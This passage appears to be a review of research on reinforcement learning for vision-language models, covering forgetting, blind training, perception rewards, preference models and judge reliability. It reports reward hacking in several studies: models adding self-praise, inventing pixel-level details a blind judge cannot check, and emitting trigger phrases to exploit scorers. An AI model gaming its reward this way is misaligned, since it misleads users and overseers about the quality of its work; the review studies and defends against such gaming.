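| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LISA | OCRBench v2 | AI2D | MMBench | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| Replay with equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 36.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights was enough to prevent the loss on LISA, but it scored 4.6 points lower on MathVerse than reasoning-only training. RECAP kept both gains. It is surprising that such small changes in weight would raise the MathVerse score by 4.7 points, and Phan and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs. The benefit of replay is more convincing than the benefit of reweighting, since every version with replay scored at least 64.8 on LISA.

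On all six tests in a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, RECAP matched or beat a method that first trains several trial models to choose fixed proportions. Giving more weight to instability slightly raised two reasoning scores but lowered scores on ChartQA and another test of reading graphics by about 4 points each, so users of the formula still have to choose between skills.

RECAP also shortened the model's reasoning on reasoning questions, from about 67 words to 27. This supports Xiaomi's view that grounding practice affects answer length on other tasks. The shorter reasoning did no apparent harm here, perhaps because even 67 words is brief compared with the thousands of tokens MiMo-VL writes.

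The protection seems to depend on how closely the replayed data resembles the skill at risk. In both RefCOCO and LISA, the model has to find an object from a description, so the replay was close to training on the test task. Replaying text-reading examples worked less well. With equal weights, the score on OCRBench v2 was lower than after reasoning-only training, which included no such examples.

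For description, a developer could replay good captions in the same way, since RECAP can use imitation as an objective and needs no program to score the captions. Phan and colleagues' text-reading data included some captions from the TextCaps dataset. However, none of the nine tests in their main experiment measures caption quality, and they did not test RECAP with objectives that use human preferences.

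## Whether a rewarded answer teaches the model to look

Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only run used real images throughout, yet the model became worse at locating objects in them. Training on questions with images therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will get better at using images. If a question asks for a length in a figure, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read the length from the figure or guessed it. Blind training is one way to find out how much the images contribute. Researchers remove the training images or replace them with blank ones, then see how much of the improvement remains.

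### Training without images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with figures. They ran 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems and varied only what came with each question: the real figure, a caption of the figure, nothing, or a plain gray image. They kept the image encoder frozen. They then tested each model on 601 new problems. The starting model solved 17.5 percent of these when it had the figures. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

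| What came with each training question | Gain, tested with figures | Share of the real-figure gain | Gain, tested without figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real figure | +23.8 | 100% | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | 72% | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | 57% | +4.4 |
| Gray image | +12.5 | 52% | +3.2 |

More than half of the improvement required no figures during training. The share was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 23.5 to 48.3 percent after training with figures and to 42.8 percent after training with gray images instead. Training with gray images therefore achieved 78 percent of the gain from training with figures (95 percent confidence interval, 64 to 92 percent), although this comparison has only one run per condition.

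A blind model can earn some reward because a few answers are guessable. With a gray image, the 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 9 percent of the test problems, which is enough to produce some groups with both right and wrong answers. From these groups the model learns, in part, to state its answer clearly, since the scoring program could not extract an answer from the starting model's response to 104 of the 601 problems. But on the other 497, blind training still recovered 51 to 54 percent of the gain. Presumably the model also got better at working through geometry problems and, at test time, applied this skill to figures it could already partly read.

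Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, also tested models blind, with text alone or blank images. Without the images, accuracy hardly fell for models trained with GRPO, and it rose by 3.5 percent on MathVista for those trained with DAPO, a related algorithm. Gao and colleagues conclude that training turns models into "blind reasoners". Ye and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion. Their models lost most of their gains when the test figures were removed, so they still used figures, even if they had learned much of their new skill without them.

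These results also affect how to read benchmark gains, because benchmarks differ in how much they depend on images. Ye and colleagues measure this with

blind retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

where chance is the score from random guessing. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 49.3 percent with images and 40.9 percent without, which makes the images look nearly irrelevant. But random guessing would score 37.7 percent, so blind retention is only 0.27. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse it is 0.66. A higher MathVerse score is therefore weak evidence that a model sees better.

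### Reading, finding and discovering

To find out which visual skills improve, Ye and colleagues separated three operations that a question about a picture can require. One of their images plots eight labeled points on a coordinate plane. The lowest is K8, at (−1, −1), and the correct answer to each question below is −1.

| Operation | What the model gets | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked value (cued readout) | The name K8 and an arrow pointing to it | Read the x-coordinate |
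| Finding a named target (find-and-bind) | The name K8 | Locate K8, then read the x-coordinate |
| Discovering a target (discovery) | "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" | Work out which point this is, locate it, then read the x-coordinate |

Each plot has a twin that differs in one fact. In this plot's twin, K8 is still the lowest point but is at (6, −1), so the correct answer to the same question changes to 6. Under the strictest scoring, the model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer to both, so it scores zero, whereas good guesses could earn it credit on a multiple-choice test.

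Ye and colleagues used such pairs to test the geometry-trained models. The smaller model's score for reading marked values rose by 14.3 points after training with real figures and by 13.8 after training with gray images, so the figures contributed almost nothing. Its score for finding named points changed little, rising by 1.8 points with real figures and falling by 2.8 with gray images. The larger model learned a little from the figures. Its score for finding named points rose by 3.5 points with real figures and by 1.2 with gray images, though the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance.

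### Higher scores with weaker grounding

Longer training led to a drop in performance. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model in two separate runs of 400 steps each, using real figures throughout. The table shows its percentage scores on the geometry test and on pairs that require finding a named point.

| Training step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Finding a point, run 1 | Finding a point, run 2 |
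|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

By the end of training, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as at the start but was worse at finding a named point in a plot. The geometry score alone would not have shown this decline. The result is somewhat less alarming because the geometry score peaked at step 200, when the score on the plot task had fallen by less than one point. A developer who stopped there would have avoided most of the loss.

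The cause is uncertain. These runs differed from the 100-step ones in length, problem selection and reward, and they also trained the image encoder. Ye and colleagues say the runs show a loss under this recipe but do not isolate one cause.

Each of the three models trained with gray images failed 45 to 51 pairs that the starting model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. All three models were wrong on 40 individual plots, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. The most common of these errors was answering 1 instead of −1, which happened 14 times. Models trained with real figures often made the same mistakes.

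The three models' identical errors look more like a shared habit in answering than the result of worse vision alone, which would probably produce more varied errors. Geometry problems mostly ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training on them may teach a model to drop minus signs. But this can't explain most of the 39 identical errors, because at most 15 fit a dropped or added minus sign.

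### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning improves a visual skill when the questions require it and the model sometimes answers them correctly. They kept GRPO and an ordinary reward, half for the correct answer and half for the format, and changed only the questions.

A program generated 720 scenes with 8 or 12 points, each as twin plots. Every plot came with a discovery question and a question about which point fits the description, making 2,880 training questions. In a third of the pairs, the target point moves. In another third, a different point becomes the target. In the rest, the image changes but the answer doesn't, so the model also has to learn which changes to ignore. Before training, Ye and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model each question without its image and sampled 16 answers per question. Only 0.3 percent of the answers were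 correct.

The discovery test used new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot. In the table below, the first three rows for trained models show averages over several runs after 30 training steps.

| Training | Discovery on 20-point plots |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Real plots, 30 steps | 74.6% |
| Gray images, 30 steps | 39.3% |
| Real plots with captions, 30 steps | 54.5% |
| Real plots, 100 steps | 87.5% |

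Blind training had produced most of the geometry gain for a model of this size, but here it produced no gain. The model trained on gray images almost never earned the reward for a correct answer, so it had little to learn from. The result confirms that the questions require the image, but it can't show what happens when a model often earns the reward without using the image.

To test this, Ye and colleagues kept the plots and added a caption to each prompt. From the captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58 percent of discovery questions on 8-point plots and 44.5 percent on 12-point plots. By step 30, the model trained with captions was answering 97 to 99 percent of its training questions correctly, about as many as the model trained without them. But on new plots without captions, it improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 in the matching runs trained without captions.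 Supplying the captions again at test time did not close the gap. Although the two models earned nearly the same reward, the one that could read answers from text learned much less about finding them in images.

Training on discovery also improved the two simpler operations, which the model had not practiced. On the 20-point plots, accuracy rose from 61 to 89 percent for reading a marked value and from 62 to 95 percent for finding a named point. Because the image encoder was frozen, these gains came from better use of the same visual information.

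Training on such plots alone made the model worse at ordinary visual questions. Its accuracy on ViRL39K, a collection of these questions, fell from 50.9 to 41.9 percent. The loss was concentrated in multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0 to 32.5 percent, perhaps because the plot questions gave the model no practice in choosing an option. When one third of the training questions were plots and the rest came from ViRL39K, the model scored 51.9 percent on ViRL39K and kept more than 80 percent of the discovery gain. Training on ViRL39K alone left discovery unchanged.

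All of this evidence comes from synthetic coordinate plots, for which a program has a record of every fact in the image. Transfer was limited even among plots, with the score rising by at most 5.3 points on a separate set of marked plots drawn in another format. Photographs are harder to use this way. A model asked what color the bananas are can guess yellow without looking, and few photographs come with a matching version in which the bananas are green.

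### What changes inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for the layers that reinforcement learning changes. They call their method "Frankenstein-style" because they assemble new models from the layers of existing ones. They studied three open training recipes whose developers had released the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

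They first measured three abilities. An answer counts toward vision if the model is right with the image but wrong when a black image replaces it. It counts toward vision-to-reasoning alignment if the model is right with the image and also right when a written description replaces it. The third measure is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning alignment | Text-only reasoning |
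|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only alignment improved in all three recipes. The declines in vision are hard to interpret, because a model that gets better at guessing with a black image loses vision points even if it sees as well as before. Blind gains like those on Geometry3K could therefore lower the vision score.

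In all three recipes, the model also drew more on the image as it wrote out its reasoning after reinforcement learning, mainly in the middle and late layers. Li and colleagues then copied the middle and late thirds of each reinforcement-trained model's layers into its predecessor. This raised alignment scores by 3 to 5 points and reasoning scores by 1 to 4. Vision scores fell by 5 and 7 points in two recipes and rose by 2 in the third. These results fit the gains that Ye and colleagues got with a frozen image encoder.

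Li and colleagues also claim that these layers are necessary for the gains, but their evidence for this is weaker. They repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen at a time. Freezing the late layers removed little of the improvement. Alignment rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in the normal run, and reasoning reached 34 in both runs.

### Rewarding what the model saw

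A developer can also reward perception itself, instead of choosing questions that require the image. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) first asked whether ordinary training improves perception. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with rewards for the final answer and its format, then examined 50 of the model's wrong answers on MathVista and traced 78 percent to misreading the image.

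Xiao and colleagues also compared how well the model read the images in 50 problems before and after training. The two versions differed on only six problems, split 4 to 2, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.69). They conclude that such training fails to improve perception. However, with six differences, only a 6 to 0 split would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

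Their remedy is a list of facts to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, solved the training problems, and a language model extracted the visual facts from its correct solutions, such as "GE = 10". Xiao and colleagues found 96 percent of these facts accurate in a manual check. During training, a judge model reads each answer and marks which facts it contains:

perception reward = facts stated correctly / facts on the list

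If the list has four facts and the answer contains three, the reward is 0.75. Training adds this to the rewards for the final answer and the format. GRPO can then learn from a question even when all five answers are correct, because they may differ in how many facts they state. Since GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, such a group produces the same advantages at any positive weight on the perception reward. This may be why changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference.

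The model trained on only 1,442 problems. It scored higher than an otherwise identical version without the perception reward on seven of eight benchmarks, and its average across all eight was 1.4 points higher. The largest gain was on MMMU, from 57.2 to 60.8. In a repeat of the 50-problem comparison, the trained and starting models differed on 12 problems, split 10 to 2, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04).

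The reward also created new ways to cheat. The model began to repeat itself, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. With a weak 7-billion-parameter judge model, the perception reward rose quickly and then leveled off, while the trained model scored lower on MathVerse and MathVision than it had at the start. The formula has no term for false statements, so an answer that includes every listed fact and several invented ones can still get the full perception reward.

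The MoCA method in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a list of facts. The model writes what it sees in separate notes between its reasoning steps, and a language model that can't see the image then tries to answer the question from the notes alone. The notes get a perception reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a question about a cost limit in a scanned contract, the notes would have to include the amount.

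MoCA also penalizes the notes and the reasoning separately when an answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6 and the adjustment factor is 0.5. If the text-only model could answer correctly from the notes, the model saw well but reasoned badly, so the penalty on the notes shrinks to −0.3. If it couldn't, the penalty on the notes grows to −0.9. The penalty on the reasoning stays at −0.6 in both cases.

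The table shows how each part of the method changed a 7-billion-parameter model's scores. The first three tests depend heavily on fine visual detail, SlideVQA contains questions about presentation slides, and the last two emphasize reasoning.

| Reward | V* | HRBench | InfoVQA | SlideVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 38.9 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
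| Final answer only | 79.7 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| With the perception reward | 83.1 | 72.5 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| With separate blame as well | 86.6 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

The perception reward and the separate blame together added 4 to 7 points on the three tests of visual detail and slightly lowered the two reasoning scores. But rewarding only the final answer had already raised the V* score by 8.3 points, so Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that such rewards fail to improve perception seems too general. Wang and colleagues' training data included many questions about small visual details, while Xiao and colleagues used only geometry. This difference fits Ye and colleagues' view that the questions determine what a model learns from a reward.

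Three people also judged whether the notes for 979 questions contained enough information to reach the answer, and the text-only model's verdict matched their majority 86 percent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the text-only model failed to use notes that people found sufficient. The vision-language model could exploit the perception reward by writing its final answer into the notes, where the text-only model could copy it. The instructions reserve the notes for what is in the image, but the reward does not enforce this.

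Gao and colleagues' method needs neither a judge nor notes. During training, the model processes each answer with three versions of the image: the original, one with random patches hidden, and one with added noise. The training objective is

GRPO objective + a × (difference between original and hidden) − b × (difference between original and noisy) − an uncertainty penalty

where each difference measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token diverge. If the model is about to write a length that it read from a figure, hiding the label should make that number much less probable, and a little noise should not. The last term stops the model from satisfying the others by becoming uncertain about everything. On ten mathematical and medical tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4 with GRPO and 69.7 with the full method. The term for hidden patches did most of the work, since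 it reached 68.1 by itself. Strictly, the method rewards dependence on the image, and a model can depend on an image that it misreads.

All three methods cover only part of what a person might want a model to notice. Xiao and colleagues leave out details such as the color of a line because they want the facts needed to solve the problem rather than a faithful caption. MoCA's test requires a stored answer, so it can't show whether a model's notes on an open-ended request mention the right things.

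### Visual errors in the strongest models

Perception is also a weak point of the best current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Across the 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 perception questions chosen to be easy for people.

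The 73 percent is approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors, although a second model's classifications gave 72 percent. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, and 58 percent of the questions include an image, so the figure describes this test, not everyday use.

More reasoning helped much less on vision questions than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent.

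Programs can score counts and positions, so the lack of a scorer can't explain why these errors remain. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The developers don't disclose how they rewarded counting and position questions, so the results can't show whether the models trained too little on them, trained on ones they could answer without looking closely, or reached a limit of their image encoders.

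## What judge models and preference models teach

A good description of a photograph has no stored count or position for a program to compare, so developers have a judge model or a preference reward model grade it. In two published recipes, Vero and MiMo-VL, these behaviors depend on such graders:

| Behavior | Example request | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | A caption for a photograph | Vero's judge model |
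| Choosing what to mention | The same caption, which has to leave most of the scene out | Vero's judge model, as part of one overall grade |
| Tone | A short, upbeat caption for a Twitter post | Vero's judge model |
| Helpful conversation | An open question about an image | Vero's judge model; MiMo-VL's preference model |
| Harmlessness | A request that invites a harmful answer | MiMo-VL's preference model |

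Neither recipe gives a separate score for the choice of what to mention, so fluent writing can offset a wrong choice in a caption's overall score.

### Building a preference model

Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* describes how the company built its preference models. Xiaomi collected requests, with and without images, from open datasets and from its own writers. It grouped similar requests to make the collection more varied, and balanced the collection between Chinese and English and between tests of helpfulness and tests of harmlessness. MiMo-VL-7B and several other leading vision-language models answered each request. An advanced vision-language model then compared the answers in pairs and ranked them.

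Xiaomi calls this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote some of the requests, but the preferences between answers came from a model.

A comparison shows only which of two answers won. To get a score for a single answer, Xiaomi used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that gives each answer a score r and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

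With equal scores, each answer has a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the preference model to lower

loss = −log(chance the formula gave to the actual winner)

which is the loss that *BaseReward* (2025) sets out for multimodal preference models in general. Suppose the model currently scores caption A at 1.2 and caption B at 0.2. If A won the comparison, the loss is 0.31. If B won, it is 1.31, and training shifts the scores further.

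Only differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score would change none of the predicted chances. Scores can therefore show which of two captions for the same image is better, which is all GRPO needs, but not whether either caption is good enough.

The formula can also turn a mild bias into a fixed bonus. Suppose the ranking model picks the more ornate of two equally accurate captions 75 percent of the time. To fit this rate, the formula sets the ornate caption's score higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The fitted preference model then scores the ornate caption higher every time, even though the ranking model picked the plain one in a quarter of comparisons.

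Xiaomi trained one preference model for text and another for requests with images, and built the second on MiMo-VL-7B itself. The second preference model may therefore misread an image in the same way as the model it grades, and so fail to penalize the mistake. To guard against reward hacking, Xiaomi used the same requests to train the preference models and to run the reinforcement learning. The preference models therefore grade answers to requests they were trained on, but the answers change during reinforcement learning and may come to differ from any in the preference models' training data.

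### A judge that never sees the image

For Vero, Sarch and colleagues prompted an existing model instead of training a grader. The judge is Qwen3-32B, a language model that doesn't take images. It receives the request, the answer and, where one exists, a reference answer. It writes a short explanation and gives a grade from 1 to 10, which becomes a reward of (grade − 1) / 9. The prompt lists naturalness, coherence, helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail as criteria to weigh in that single grade.

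The prompt also states that the judge will not see the image and should treat the reference as the truth about what the image shows. Suppose the reference is "A woman in a red coat walks a dog on the beach." The judge can catch the error if the model's caption makes the coat blue, but if the caption adds a lighthouse on the horizon, the judge cannot check whether there is one. A caption that omits the dog may lose points, but only because the reference's writer chose to mention it. So the judge mostly teaches the model to mention the details that the reference mentions. Without a reference, the judge can grade little more than style and plausibility.

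In preliminary runs, the model learned to raise its grade without describing the image any better. It added remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements" and statements that its descriptions covered every detail. It also invented precise details, such as a "15px vertical gap between username and password fields" on a login screen, exact color codes for a gradient, or the size of a font. Nobody can read such values reliably from a screenshot, but they look thorough, and a judge without the image can't check them.

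Sarch and colleagues responded by adding a rule to the judge's prompt. Any answer that contains self-praise or addresses the judge gets a 1, however good the rest is. Suppose four captions in a group get a 7 and a fifth, equally good, gets a 1 for ending with self-praise. The fifth gets an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5, so training quickly discourages the habit.

Sarch and colleagues report that the stricter prompt overcame the gaming, but they give examples of the problem rather than counts from before and after the change. The evidence is more convincing for self-praise, which a judge can recognize from the text alone. The prompt's only safeguard against invented measurements is a general instruction to lower the grade for padding that adds no information, and a made-up pixel gap looks like information to a judge that can't see the screenshot. The recovery in captioning scores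 isn't conclusive, because Qwen3-32B also did some of that grading.

### How GRPO amplifies a judge's taste

A judge can also distort training when no answer tries to game it. Suppose the model writes five equally accurate captions of a street scene, and the judge grades them 7, 7, 8, 7 and 9 because it favors a literary style. The average is 7.6 and the spread is 0.8, so the advantages are:

| Caption | Grade | Advantage |
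|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | −0.75 |
| Plain | 7 | −0.75 |
| Slightly literary | 8 | +0.50 |
| Plain | 7 | −0.75 |
| Very literary | 9 | +1.75 |

In the earlier counting example, each correct count of the mugs had an advantage of +1.22. Here the most literary caption has a larger advantage, although it describes the street no better than the others.

Dividing by the spread causes much of this. Some versions of GRPO skip that step and use only the distance from the group's average. On Vero's scale of 0 to 1, the literary caption would then get +0.16 and a correct count would get +0.60. Vero does divide by the spread, so even a slight bias can have this effect.

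Random grading errors do less harm than a consistent bias. Random errors favor a literary caption for one image and a plain one for the next, so their effects largely cancel out over thousands of images. If the judge consistently scores literary captions higher, training keeps moving the model toward that style, and more training data would strengthen the tendency.

### How often judges agree with people

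*Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests whether a judge picks the answer that human experts preferred. It has 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, writing text mixed with images, and reasoning about images. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) lists the accuracy of many judges on this benchmark, where random choice would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Average of four tasks | Reasoning about images |
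|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| MJ1 | 77.0 | 76.4 |

People score above 90 percent, so the best judges in the table make more than twice as many errors as people do. These judges date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The open models that developers can run cheaply during training are much closer to chance. GPT-4o, which graded MiMo-VL's answers on VibeEval, is barely above chance on the reasoning pairs. However, those pairs come from strong models and may be harder to tell apart than the VibeEval answers it graded.

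The human figure is high partly because the benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed. A pair that split the experts evenly, such as a plain caption and a literary one, would be excluded, so the benchmark can't test how a judge handles questions of taste. It also has no captioning task, and only 350 of the reasoning pairs have text-only answers. Its scores are at best a rough guide to how well a model would grade descriptions.

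Kumar and colleagues trained a judge called MJ1 from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that scored 58.5 before training. MJ1 must first describe the images, then list the claims in each answer, check each claim against its own description, compare the answers on a set of criteria, and finally grade them from 1 to 10, with no ties. This order is meant to counter models' tendency to rely less on an image as they write more.

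Kumar and colleagues first had the model imitate examples of such reasoning, then trained it with GRPO. The reward has three parts: up to 0.2 for the format, 1 for preferring the same answer as the stored label, and 1 for sticking with its choice when the two answers swap places. The last part corrects a bias toward the first answer, which the model had been choosing about twice as often as the second. Once someone has recorded which of two answers they prefer, a program can score a model's choice between them, even if it can't score how well a model writes an answer.

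The result is impressive for a small model, but MJ1 may be less accurate on other kinds of requests because its training data covered much the same tasks as the benchmark, including 38,000 examples of image editing and 12,000 of image generation. Without training, the fixed order improved accuracy on 500 reasoning pairs by only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

Overlap between training and test data can also make a judge look better than it is. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in another test, VL-RewardBench, also appear in RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models trained on RLAIF-V were right on 80 percent of those pairs, while models that had never seen them were right on 60 to 64 percent. The models trained on RLAIF-V had no lead on the remaining pairs.

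The same work compares two ways of getting a preference from one 32-billion-parameter model. When the model wrote out its verdict as a judge, it scored 64.6 on Multimodal RewardBench 2. A probe that produced a single number, as Xiaomi's preference models do, scored 59.9. Progress since the first version of the benchmark is hard to measure because the two versions use different pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) found that the best judges of the time reached 72 percent on the first version.

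Kumar and colleagues also tested the untrained model with a blank gray square in place of each image, and its accuracy fell close to chance. Vero's judge never gets an image, but unlike the judge in this test, it usually has a reference. Its grades therefore probably depend heavily on how much of the image the reference describes.

### Programs and judges make different errors

Program checks also make mistakes, as with the herring gull. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors, most of them on text. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while judge models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of math problems, a program rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same kind of answers rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong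 ones.

There are exceptions in both directions. One program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored number was 10,000 or more, and one reward model rejected 39.2 percent of correct answers while accepting only 2 percent of wrong ones.

If errors strike at random, their effect is easy to calculate. For rewards of 1 and 0, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

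J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

J is 0.90 for the mathematics program and 0.50 for the language model. Learning would then be slower with the judge but still go in the right direction, as long as J stays above 0. At J = 0, the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favors wrong answers.

Experiments broadly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, so the formula isn't a guarantee. It also fails when the model can learn what triggers an error.

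### When errors delay, stall or ruin training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add a known flaw to the scorer and still track how many answers were actually correct. They trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

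| Flaw in the scorer | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts any answer close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

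Rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the scorer rejected answers in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. But if the scorer rejects every correct answer to one kind of question, the model has nothing to learn from on those questions.

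Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When the scoring accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was earning the reward by about step 50. Nearly all the answers in each group then received the same reward, and training stopped improving the model. Too wide a tolerance for reading charts could have the same effect, so that the model reads every bar approximately and never gets more precise.

The two trigger words show why similar flaws can have very different results. The model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct scorer. The model that learned to write "python" began writing text that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

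Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the trigger would have under a correct scorer. Suppose two of four answers are right, and a correct scorer would give the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 0, while one that appears only in the two wrong answers has −1. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and mostly to a stall if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before the model could learn to exploit them.

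For Vero, this suggests that self-praise is more like "Certainly", since a model can add it to a good caption. Invented measurements may be more like "python" if a list of pixel gaps and color codes replaces the description a person wanted. Nobody has tested this on captions, and captioning is much harder than arithmetic.

The scorer's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted near misses to one side of the correct answer, the scorer accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse. The reward now pushed the model to always overestimate or always underestimate. Similarly, a judge that agrees with people 77 percent of the time could do more harm than a less accurate one if its errors all favor the same style.

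Judges used in practice have such flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way. In another study, researchers gave judges eight biases, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so other model families may be more or less prone to exploiting judges.

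### Why training records don't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, detect such a problem from the rewards when the scorer is the only source of information about correctness. Suppose the judge gives a 9 both to a caption that mentions a real lighthouse and to another that mentions an invented one. The training record would be identical if the first lighthouse were invented and the second were real, so developers can't use it to determine which caption is false, even if they collect more grades from the same judge.

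The average reward can even rise while quality falls. If the scorer accepts 60 percent of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 48 percent of all answers are both correct and accepted. If it later accepts 80 percent and half of those are wrong, that share falls to 40 percent. Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Before this training, they had deliberately taught the model to copy the hint in some of its answers, so the experiment shows how fast such copying can spread, not how often it arises.

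The remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers with a reliable check. Moya and colleagues used the audits to make wrong answers less likely, and adjusted each update so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. The model reached 97.2 percent correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 percent when only a random quarter were.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy by replacing the flawed scorer with a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct scorer in one step out of ten, the model's progress was delayed but no longer stalled. Preventing the collapse required the correct scorer in one step out of two. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct work.

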